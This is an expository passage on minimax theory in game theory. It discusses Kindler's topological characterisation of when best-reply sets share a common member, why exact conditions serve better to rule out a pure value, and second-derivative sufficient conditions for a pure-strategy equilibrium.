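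Jürgen Kindler characterised intersection properties by means of topologies, and Simons describes the result. A closely related version is easy to prove. For each x, let C(x) be the set of replies that hold x to a level c, and suppose that none of these sets is empty. They have a common member, which caps the payoff at c, if and only if one can choose topologies on X and Y such that

- Y is compact, every C(x) is closed, and finite intersections of these sets are connected;
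- for every closed set F in Y, the x for which C(x) does not meet F form an open set;
- for every set V of player 2's strategies, the x that earn more than c against all of V form a connected set.

If such topologies exist, an argument like Komiya's shows that the sets have a common member. Conversely, suppose y* is in all of them. Let the closed sets of Y be the empty set and every set that contains y*, and let the only open sets of X be X and the empty set. Then all the conditions hold. Y is compact because the only open set that contains y* is Y itself, and any set that contains y* is connected because any two of its nonempty closed subsets share y*. So connectedness is necessary in this sense, but the topologies are defined using the solution y*.

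Exact conditions are more useful for proving that a game has no pure value than that it has one. One mixture that guarantees more than L is enough to prove there is none, such as the coin toss between 0 and 1 in the game with payoff (x − y)². To prove that a game has a pure value by the same criterion, we would have to rule out every such mixture for both players and then prove that a mixed value exists. The criteria of Pinelis and Bachir do not avoid this work, since they replace only the topological premises and still assume a form of concavity and convexity.

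Sufficient conditions are much easier to check. For a smooth payoff on two closed and bounded intervals, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the second derivative in x is never positive and the second derivative in y is never negative. One can check this without finding the value, even though there are infinitely many pairs of strategies. A finite table needs no such theorem because every entry can be checked directly.
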